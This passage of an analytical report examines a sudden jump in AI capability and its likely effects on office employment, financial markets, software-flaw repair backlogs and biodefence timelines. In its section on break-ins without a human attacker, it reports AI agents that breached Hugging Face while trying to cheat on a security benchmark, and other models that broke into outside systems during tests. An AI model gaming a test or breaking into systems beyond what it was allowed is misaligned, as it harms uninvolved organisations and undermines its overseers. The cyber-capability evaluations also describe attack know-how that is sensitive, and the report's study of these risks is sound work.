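| 10 years | 50,000 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

Speed matters in this calculation only because people find new jobs in the meantime. If nobody did, unemployment would rise by 3.5 points whether the losses took one year or ten. But faster losses would probably also slow rehiring, since half a million newly displaced people each month would compete for the same openings. A fairer comparison may therefore be a rise of 2.7 points over one year against 0.3 over ten, a ninefold difference.

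At the slower pace, firms would cut about 1 per cent of office jobs a year over ten years. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year, so firms could make many of these cuts by leaving posts empty instead of dismissing people.

Displacing 30 per cent of office jobs would triple every figure in the table, giving a rise of 6 to 8 points if it happened within a year. The calculation leaves out graduates who never get a first job and people who lose their jobs because others spend less. Some displaced people would also stop looking for work, so official statistics would no longer count them as unemployed, even though they had no income.

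The one-tenth assumption is an illustration, not a forecast. It means losing 6 million jobs in a year, which would cut American employment by nearly 4 per cent, about sixteen times the annual rate implied by the survey of executives. But if the earlier estimates of the AI workforce are right, a shortage of chips would not prevent losses on that scale.

Speed also matters in the economic model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). The model assumes that AI reduces the labour needed for existing products but also makes it worthwhile to sell more of them and to launch new ones. If firms could expand at once, total paid hours would not fall. Because expansion takes time, a sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent immediately. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of one per cent and recover after about seven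 years.

Both authors work for micro1, an AI company, so their optimism warrants some caution. The recovery in their model also depends on new products needing people. AI still requires some human review and correction, and a founder eventually hires staff. If a jump produced AI that could run a new business with almost no human help, many new firms might create few jobs.

### Why new jobs arrive late

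Jobs have usually come back in different firms from those that lost them. Esposito and Zhang found that new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, while existing firms lost a net total of almost a million. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of workers.

In industries where patents suggested more automation, job losses came first. By 1982, a typical increase in exposure to automation was associated with a loss of about 5 points of employment at older firms and a gain of less than 1 point at newer ones. By 1998, the estimated gain at newer firms had grown to about 6 points, which would mean recovery took most of two decades, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish that this happened.

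A jump lasting months would be over before most new firms had found customers. Payroll statistics could exaggerate the problem, because they leave out founders who work alone for a year. But a company that may start hiring in three years is little help to someone who has just lost a job.

### The shocks of 2020 and of trade with China

US unemployment rose much faster than in the worked example when the pandemic closed workplaces in 2020. It went from 3.5 per cent in February to 14.8 per cent in April, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At the rehiring rates in the table, AI would have to displace roughly 40 to 55 per cent of office jobs within a year to cause as large a rise.

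Yet unemployment was down to 6.7 per cent by December 2020. Most people who were out of work in April were on temporary layoff, so their employers had the same jobs to offer when they reopened. Large government payments kept up household incomes in the meantime. The comparison shows that a modern economy can survive a very sudden loss of work, but it is a poor guide to recovery, because a firm that had replaced its accounts department with AI would have no reason to call the staff back.

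Growing trade with China had the opposite pattern. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that the United States lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to competition from Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later found that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still lower in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in imports had levelled off. Many people neither moved away nor found comparable work nearby.

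Cunningham and colleagues suggest that moving workers between industries may cost more when the change is faster, and cite the China shock as a possible example. But that shock was slow compared with a jump in AI capability. At the pace of the one-year example, AI would displace 2.4 million people in five months. The China shock is better evidence that even slow change can do lasting damage when it is concentrated in a few places.

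Office work is less concentrated than furniture making was. A furniture town may have had one large employer, while an accountant in Chicago has thousands of possible employers within reach and often has more savings than a furniture worker did. But a furniture worker could at least try to become a clerk, whereas AI could reduce demand for clerks, accountants and junior programmers at the same time. After a large jump in AI capability, jobs could disappear as suddenly as they did in 2020 and, like those in the furniture towns, not return.

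### Whether mass unemployment would destroy demand

Todd argues that rising wages, household wealth and government transfers would sustain demand as AI advances. He is responding to critics who argue that if AI takes people's jobs, nobody will be able to buy what it produces. He writes that more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000 and would quickly become multimillionaires. The government collects about a quarter of output in taxes and redistributes most of that revenue.

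The critics' claim is too strong. At the end of the one-year example, 3.6 million people are out of work. If they had earned $90,000 a year each, they would be losing about $320 billion a year in pay, or roughly 1 per cent of American output. Their former employers keep that money as profit, pay it to AI companies or pass it on to customers through lower prices.

When income shifts from office workers to other recipients, demand falls to the extent that the recipients spend less of it. Suppose office workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and the recipients spend 40. Demand then falls by about $160 billion, or 0.5 per cent of output, before any knock-on effects. If AI displaced half of all office jobs in a year, the direct fall would be about 2.6 per cent of output. That would be a serious recession, and fear could make it worse, but most spending would continue. Spending on data centres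 and power stations would offset part of the fall.

But Todd's reply does little for people who lose their jobs. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of all shares, while the poorer half own about one per cent. A typical household holds much of its wealth in its home, which it cannot easily spend. An unemployed homeowner may struggle to borrow against it, because banks want to see an income.

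The word "quickly" is also doubtful. A household with $100,000 needs a twentyfold gain to reach $2 million. In Epoch AI's GATE model, which already assumes very fast growth, output takes up to five years to double. If the household's wealth grew at the same rate, it would have $200,000 by then. Share prices could rise much sooner if investors expected later growth, but most of that gain would go to people who were already rich.

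Many dismissed workers would start receiving unemployment insurance within weeks, but most American states pay it for no more than 26 weeks. Someone who lost a job at the start of the one-year displacement would run out of benefits halfway through it, unless Congress had extended them. Most states also cap the amount, so a well-paid office worker would receive a small share of their former pay. New graduates who have never worked usually do not qualify, although they are likely to be among the first people affected.

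Tax revenue could also fall just when governments needed it. The US federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If wages fell and profits rose, revenue would drop unless taxes on profits made up the difference. Todd is probably right that total income would be enough to sustain demand, but getting it to people who lost their jobs would require new laws.

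### How share prices could move before jobs do

A share price depends on the profits investors expect years ahead, so it can collapse while a company still has all its customers and staff. Suppose a software company makes a profit of $100 million a year. If investors expect this to continue indefinitely and discount future money at 8 per cent a year, the company is worth $1.25 billion. If they decide that AI will wipe out the profit after five years, it is worth about $400 million, or 68 per cent less, even though this year's profit is unchanged.

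Something like this happened on a smaller scale in early February 2026. Shares in software and legal-information companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that helped Claude with legal work and other office tasks. The add-ons had been available for only a few days, so investors were reacting to revenue they expected the companies to lose later.

A lower share price can then cause the job losses that investors feared. Technology firms pay many employees partly in shares, so when the price falls they may have to offer more cash to keep staff. They also find it harder to raise money, and managers under pressure to protect profits can freeze hiring immediately. If investors have overestimated AI, people may lose opportunities even though it could not have done their work.

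### Credit and interest rates

Lenders look ahead too. A company with a loan due in three years usually plans to replace it with a new one. If banks doubt the company will still have customers by then, they may refuse to lend or demand much higher interest, so the company has to start saving cash now. Lenders could also become more cautious about mortgages for young lawyers or programmers, which would affect house prices before many of them had lost their jobs.

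Expectations of very fast growth could disrupt credit in another way. Esposito and Zhang's model includes a standard formula for the interest rate:

interest rate = impatience + σ × growth in consumption

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates have to be higher to persuade them to. In the model's main version, the interest rate rises by 0.6 percentage points (σ = 0.6) for each percentage point increase in expected annual growth. If expected growth rose from 2 to 20 per cent a year, the interest rate would therefore rise by 10.8 percentage points.

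Even a smaller change could do damage. A bond that makes a single payment in ten years loses about 38 per cent of its value if the interest rate rises from 2 to 7 per cent. Banks and pension funds hold a lot of long-term debt. Governments would also pay more to borrow just as more people claimed benefits. However, the formula treats everyone as sharing in the growth. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. The effect on interest rates therefore depends partly on who expects to gain from the jump in AI capability.

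### Debt for data centres

AI companies depend on the same expectations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. Suppose a data-centre company borrows $100 billion at 7 per cent to buy chips with a useful life of five years. To repay the loan over those five years, it must pay about $24 billion a year, whether or not the data centre has electricity and customers. Local opposition alone led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

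Faster AI progress would not necessarily protect these lenders. If software improved so much that each chip could do the work of many people, chips might become more valuable, or customers might need fewer of them. In January 2025, investors bet on weaker demand after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that had been cheap to train, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. A software intelligence explosion would create the same uncertainty about chip demand on a larger scale.

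The market fall of November 2026, when President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia, is poor evidence about what investors expected AI to do to jobs, because it reflected uncertainty about who would run the main supplier of AI chips. But the fall suggests that trouble at one AI company can now move the whole market.

A large enough fall in financial markets could slow the jump in AI capability. AI companies that could no longer raise money would have to buy fewer chips, and if experiments need growing amounts of computing power, research would slow. But the companies would still own the chips they had already installed, and one that needed only better software could keep using them while its suppliers and lenders were in trouble.

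## Computer attacks and defence

In computer security, attackers and defenders can both use a new AI model immediately, because their tools and targets are digital. A jump in capability would immediately speed up the search for software flaws, but much of the work of fixing them would still have to wait for people. After a defender finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a repair (a patch), test that the patch breaks nothing else and release it. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch.

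A narrow jump is likely here for both commercial and technical reasons. AI companies train their models to read and write code because customers pay for it, and the same skills help with finding and exploiting flaws, as Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*.

The nearest real case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public because of its skill at attacking software. In that field, AI moved ahead of its earlier trend within weeks, while the world's software and its maintainers stayed the same. Defenders faced fairly favourable conditions because the change was smaller than a full capability jump and Anthropic controlled who could use the model.

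### What Mythos Preview could do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated company networks and on puzzles in which a model has to break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level puzzles. Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

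The simulated networks are harder because an attacker has to chain many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

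A newer version of the same model soon did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. AISI says its estimate of what AI can do can change noticeably with later versions of one model, so such a gain can come without a product launch.

AISI also tracks the length of security tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about threefold a year. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI does not know whether the two models began a faster trend or were a one-off, partly because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

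None of the simulated networks had staff or software actively defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended organisations by itself once it had been given access to their networks. The results are good evidence about such organisations, but not about a company with a competent security team.

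### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could repair it before attackers obtained a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Earlier in the year, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. The two searches took place under different conditions, so the ratio between their totals is only a rough guide to the models' relative abilities.

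Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code in such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those rated serious. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094, about six in ten of those checked, as serious.

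By the same date Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6 per cent. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, recorded these figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, and explained that "disclosed" meant reported to the maintainers, not made public. The 1,596 flaws come from a different count than the 10,000 serious ones, so the 6 per cent does not measure how quickly Glasswing's partners repaired their own software.

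### How the backlog grows

The simplest model of the backlog is:

unrepaired flaws = flaws reported − flaws repaired

An early snapshot makes repair look worse than it is, because maintainers have had no time to work on the newest reports. Suppose they receive 100 reports a week and repair every flaw exactly ten weeks after hearing of it.

| Weeks since reporting began | Reported | Repaired | Share repaired | Unrepaired |
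|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 0 | 0% | 600 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 200 | 17% | 1,000 |
| 26 | 2,600 | 1,600 | 62% | 1,000 |
| 52 | 5,200 | 4,200 | 81% | 1,000 |

These maintainers work equally hard throughout, yet someone who looked in week 6 would conclude that they had done nothing. After week 10 the backlog levels off at the number of reports per week multiplied by the number of weeks each repair takes.

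People who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before publishing it, and Anthropic explained in May that most of that period remained. It also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. But it conceded that part of the problem was real, because some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, or 12 per cent. That share had doubled, as the model predicts, but the backlog had tripled from 1,499 to 4,458 instead of levelling off. Over the 23 weeks between the two counts, reported flaws grew by about 149 a week and known repairs by about 23, so repairs would have had to come more than six times as fast to keep the backlog level.

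Patches for the first group have also been slow. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39 per cent of that group more than five months later. The true share could be higher if Anthropic has overlooked patches or if some early reports were mistaken. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company has since stopped counting many reports because they duplicated its other findings.

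Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch. If that average held for all reported flaws, 149 reports a week would leave a backlog of only about 300. But the average presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers chose to repair and leaves out those still waiting.

Another queue has formed before the reports go out. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, but outside firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the pace. Many of the remaining candidates may be duplicates or mistakes. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company also tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending large numbers of reports. If a new model found flaws ten times as fast, most of the extra flaws would join this queue.

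Flaws are repaired faster when the people who find them own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. This was roughly 30 times the later rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. The customers didn't have to persuade a volunteer to act, though their flaws may also have been easier to repair. Repair is therefore limited mostly by a shortage of people with the authority and time to change the code, and much less by a shortage of AI that can suggest patches.

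### Schneier's objections

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, disputes how much of this was new. In April, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the announcement a successful publicity move. He noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. In June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it strange that almost nothing had been patched, thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

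Schneier's comparison of Mythos with other models may partly reflect which version of Mythos people tested. According to Epoch AI, an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in security skills, while Glasswing's partners received a much stronger one from April. AISI's results fit this account. The first version it tested and GPT-5.5 each finished the simulation The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while the newer Mythos finished it in 6 and was the only model to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower. But these simulations test whole attacks, and Schneier was writing about finding flaws, so he could still be right. A reader of his blog, though, understood that Aisle had told the small models exactly where to look, in which case the test left out most of the search.

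The backlog model makes the small number of patches less strange, since much of it can be explained by overworked maintainers and the fact that the count was taken early. His complaint about the data has held up better. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's published records with each other after almost five months. He found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but only 202 in the detailed ledger behind it. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 per cent. Eighteen flaws had already been patched when Anthropic reported them.

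Anthropic has published more since then. Each entry in the ledger now carries a digital fingerprint of the finding, so outsiders can later check that nobody has rewritten it. But the ledger covers only open-source software, and outsiders cannot use it to check the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic and its partners counted in May.

Schneier nevertheless shares the alarm. He thinks AI will uncover many previously unknown flaws, whether the change came with Mythos, six months earlier or six months later. He also thinks defenders currently have an advantage, because finding a flaw to fix it is easier than finding it and building an attack, but he expects that advantage to shrink as better models reach the public. If he is right that older models could already find such flaws, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos gave defenders less time than it seemed to.

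### Whether attacks followed

Large software makers disclosed far more flaws after April. Epoch AI (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, added to the public catalogue. They added around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos. Some of the increase may come from greater interest in finding flaws. Companies usually publish an entry when they release a patch, so the rise suggests that large firms were repairing their products. It also meant that their customers had several times as many patches to install.

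Attacks increased more slowly than the number of published flaws, which grew by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 495 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in that period, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months. If exploitation had grown as fast as publication, there would have been about 650. Attackers exploited around 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, close to Garrity's figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

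VulnCheck counted 1,061 published flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent of all flaws. Anthropic's project accounted for 126 of the 1,061 flaws and one of the 14 exploited. Garrity concluded that the danger had been real but modest, and overhyped. The finding suits VulnCheck's business, which helps customers pick out the few flaws that matter, but the company published its counts and they are the best independent evidence available.

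One of his measures points the other way, as the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But attackers were already speeding up before Mythos. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that confirmed exploitation of newly published serious flaws had doubled during 2025, from 71 to 146. Recorded Future (2026) reviewed attacks in the first half of 2026 and found that, in most of the AI use it could observe, AI helped people use existing methods rather than carrying out fully autonomous attacks.

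These figures are weaker evidence than Garrity's conclusion suggests. His data end in June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement and before the largest monthly total of published flaws. If July's flaws took the median time to come under attack, the first evidence would appear in late September or October. Most of the AI-found flaws in his count were reported for repair. A criminal who found a flaw with AI would not have labelled it as AI-found, so the 1.3 per cent is a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers. Counting exploited flaws also leaves out how many victims each one had.

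Most attackers did not have Mythos during those months either. The modest rise could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, or that restricting the model worked.

### When more discovery helps defenders

An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, which suggests that better tools for finding flaws favour attack. But a piece of software has a limited number of flaws, so a defender with good enough tools could find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, combined these two facts in a model:

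flaws only the attacker has = A × (N − D) ÷ N

The attacker can expect to know of A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed, where N is the number of flaws in the software, A is the number the attacker finds, and D is the number the defender finds. The fraction is the share of flaws the defender has missed. If both sides find 10 out of 100 flaws, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender has missed. If both find 50, the expected number rises to 25. If both find 90, it falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, it is zero. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

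In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. Project Glasswing shows how important that assumption is. The table therefore includes cases where the defender repairs only some of the flaws it finds. The one-in-eight repair rate is close to the share of open-source flaws reported by Anthropic that had a known patch in November.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs half | If it repairs one in eight |
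|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

When repairs are slow, defenders never reach the later stage that should favour them. Each improvement in finding software flaws gives attackers more to exploit, even if defenders have the same tools.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume the two sides find flaws independently. If both used the same AI model, they would probably find many of the same ones, which would favour a defender who searched first. The duplicates among Anthropic's findings, and the 18 flaws that had patches before it reported them, suggest such overlap is common. This overlap is the best argument for giving defenders early access to a model.

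The value of that access depends on how long it lasts. The open-weight lag is about four months, or roughly 17 weeks, and a 90-day disclosure period takes up 13 of them. If disclosure took the full 90 days, organisations would have about four weeks to install the patches before attackers had a comparable model. A jump could also leave defenders less time to finish repairs before the next model arrived. If each new model exposed another thousand flaws that took 12 weeks to repair, defenders could keep up with a new model every six months but would fall behind with one every six weeks. Newer models can find flaws that earlier ones missed, as Mythos Preview did when it found its 271 Firefox flaws after Claude Opus 4.6 had already searched the browser.

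The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Programmers who use AI write much more code, and some of it will be faulty. But Murphy and Stone expect a large long-run shift towards defence because AI can review code before release. Most of the code in use today predates such reviews.

Whether AI favours attack or defence overall therefore has no single answer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the question is probably not very useful, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is hard to do reliably, because a tool that finds flaws for defenders may also help attackers exploit them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. Defenders do best when they own the software, can update it centrally and get the model first, and worst when they depend on someone else to write the patch or when thousands of separate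 organisations have to install it.

### Organisations that are slow to update

Murphy and Stone call organisations of this last kind "trailing-edge". They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

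Releasing a patch can put organisations that have not yet installed it in more danger, because attackers can study the patch to work out what it repairs. Doing so used to take considerable skill. One researcher, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and public information, exploited several serious published flaws within hours. Mythos Preview is far more capable, so an organisation that installs patches after a month could now be exposed for most of that month. Anthropic says that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

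Such delays allowed the WannaCry attack of 2017 to lock the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and cause more than $4 billion in losses, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. That same year, the credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning but overlooked one old application. Attackers used it to steal records on about 148 million Americans.

Many slow organisations have escaped so far because attacking them was not worth the trouble. Suppose a break-in at a small firm takes $5,000 worth of a skilled criminal's time and brings in $2,000 on average. Nobody would attempt it for profit. If AI cut the cost to $200, the same firm and thousands like it would become good targets, even though their defences were no worse. Murphy and Stone also expect that AI will let less skilled people carry out attacks and will make attackers harder for the police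 to trace.

AI could also help defenders. A system that kept a list of a company's machines might have found Equifax's forgotten application, and defenders may eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. But each company has its own mixture of old and new systems, so installing such tools could take months or years. Even a careful company may have to wait for a supplier to fix a flaw. After Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, was disclosed in 2014, owners of some industrial equipment waited weeks for the manufacturer's update. Others never got one because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

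In August 2025, Murphy and Stone predicted a surge in exploitation, with attackers soon overwhelming many unprepared organisations. The data do not yet show this surge, so the forecast remains unproven, but their explanation of why many organisations would be unprepared is well supported.

### Break-ins without a human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had chosen it as a target. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a computer-security benchmark, and the agents broke in while trying to cheat on the test. According to Epoch AI, they combined at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the scoring worked.

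Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report. Anthropic then announced that its models had also broken into outside systems several times during tests, without using any complex flaws. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three organisations were affected and that the tests had been misconfigured.

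A criminal weighs the likely profit against the risk of arrest. The agents at Hugging Face had no such reasons to hold back, and they started the attack for a goal as harmless as a good test score. An organisation with nothing worth stealing could therefore become a target because it obstructed an agent's task. The Anthropic incidents suggest that such attacks do not require exceptional hacking skill.

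OpenAI had set its agents to work on hacking tasks, so the incidents are much better evidence about security tests than about agents that book travel or write reports. They do not show that AI agents attack people at random. But rare accidents become frequent when the AI workforce is large. Nobody has measured how often AI workers break into outside systems. At an invented rate of one break-in per million working days, a workforce of 7 million would cause seven a day.

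### Many small losses or one large failure

A wave of computer break-ins at shops, schools and small firms would disrupt society differently from a power grid failure. Attackers already favour small targets. One third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data were in website software, many of them in WordPress add-ons. In the second quarter of 2026, Rapid7 (2026) counted 881 American organisations on lists of ransomware victims, whose files criminals had locked or stolen to demand payment.

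At that pace there would be about 3,500 listed victims a year, or roughly one for every 1,700 American businesses with employees. Many victims never appear on such lists, so the real risk is higher, but even ten times as many listed victims would be only about 0.6 per cent of businesses a year. The losses would be serious for those businesses and for people whose passwords or medical records leaked, and everyone would pay more for insurance and security, but most of the economy would keep working.

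A large rise in such losses is plausible during a jump. AISI's tests show that AI can attack weakly defended networks, and many networks are weakly defended and slow to be patched by their owners. There is no clear evidence yet that the rise has begun, and data for the second half of 2026 will be a much better test than data for the first half.

The evidence that critical infrastructure would fail is weaker. Mythos Preview completed the simulation with industrial control systems in 3 of 10 attempts, but it faced no active defence. Rapid7 also describes campaigns against critical infrastructure by groups aligned with Iran, North Korea and Russia, some aimed at industrial controls, so capable attackers are interested. Repairs are also slower there. In *Anthropic’s Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026), Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe Security said that AI was finding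 ways to attack faster than organisations could realistically make repairs, especially in factories and power grids. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve considered the danger to banks serious enough to meet with them.

To cause a blackout, an attacker has to get into a network, reach the machines that control the physical equipment, understand them and do damage that the operators cannot quickly undo. Criminals usually have little to gain from a blackout, while a government might save the ability to cause one for a war.

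Past disruptions were often accidental. The group that attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages, but drivers across the American South began panic buying. WannaCry severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day, and its makers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. Neither attack needed advanced AI or caused a lasting collapse.

A longer failure would be more likely if many organisations lost the same vulnerable software at the same time. Murphy and Stone warn that a sudden wave of attacks could exhaust the supply of security specialists. If a country had 1,000 teams that each took two weeks to rebuild a damaged network, they could restore 500 organisations a week. If 5,000 organisations lost their systems at once, the last would wait ten weeks, and a hospital could be among them unless someone set priorities.

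## Biological weapons and the pace of medical defence

Chan and colleagues use the difference between software patches and vaccines to explain how biological threats could outpace the measures against them during a capability jump. A software company can send a finished patch to millions of computers in a day, whereas vaccine doses have to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus then spreads on its own, while a vaccine still needs trials, factories and nurses.

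### Why attackers have the advantage

Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and three co-authors at RAND, an American research institute. According to Stephen Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), which summarises the study, four of the five asymmetries it describes favour attackers. Pathogens multiply exponentially, while vaccines must be developed, tested, approved and manufactured. Defence also costs far more than attack, and stockpiles and staff must be funded indefinitely. An attacker chooses one pathogen, place and time, but defenders face more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants. Attackers can also try again after failing, whereas a single failure of defence could be catastrophic.

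Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, while attackers must work in secret. Aveggio's team expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI more capable.

The point about failure seems too pessimistic. Each failed attempt gives the police another chance to notice, and defenders don't have to prevent every infection. An outbreak dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so several imperfect measures together can stop it.

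A fast response matters most at the start of an outbreak. Suppose 100 people have a new disease when doctors recognise it, and the number doubles every week. There would be about 100,000 cases after ten weeks and 3.3 million after fifteen. A response five weeks earlier would face one thirty-second as many cases. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but early delays still do the most harm.

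### From detection to mass vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best benchmark because no earlier vaccine against a new disease had arrived so quickly. The table covers Moderna's vaccine, except for the last row, which covers all COVID-19 vaccines.

| Step | Time in 2020 and 2021 | What faster AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the outbreak and publish the virus's genome | First known patients in December 2019, genome public by 11 January | Spot unusual cases sooner, if clinics collect and share samples |
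| Design the vaccine | 2 days | Almost nothing left to save |
| Make and check the first doses | 9 weeks | Some of the planning and analysis |
| Run early and middle trials | 19 weeks | Choose doses better, but immune responses take weeks |
| Run the final trial until first results | 16 weeks | Recruit volunteers faster, but some must still catch the disease |
| Review the evidence | 5 weeks | Much of the reading |
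| Make and give doses worldwide | Most of 2021 before half the world had a first dose | Improve schedules, but not replace machinery or nurses |

Moderna's vaccine took about 49 weeks to get from the publication of the virus's genome to American authorisation, and trials took 35 of those weeks. A perfect design tool would have saved two days. If AI had also halved the time to the first doses and cut the review to one week, the total would have fallen by only about eight weeks. The virus had reached nearly every country by March 2020, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose that month.

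COVID-19 vaccines were still slow to reach many people after they were authorised. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. Countries without an effective vaccine also had to rely on restrictions for longer. In *Pathogen as Policy*, a Hudson Institute paper, Sobolik blames China's harsh zero-COVID rules on inferior vaccines and lower vaccination rates.

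AI could save much more time if researchers used it before an outbreak. They could design and test prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, then adapt the closest one when a new virus appeared. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days. mRNA vaccines suit this plan because manufacturers can switch to a new disease by changing only the RNA sequence, according to War on the Rocks (2026). But the same article calls detection and delivery harder problems, since people may carry a disease for days or weeks before doctors recognise an attack.

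Other defences don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Turner mentions disinfecting air and surfaces, and *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) looks for physical measures that could protect civilians against especially challenging threats. Such measures could work from the first day of an outbreak, but only in buildings that already had the equipment.

### A laboratory test with beginners

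The defensive timeline matters for AI policy only if AI makes an attack more likely. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models give beginners practical laboratory skills. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

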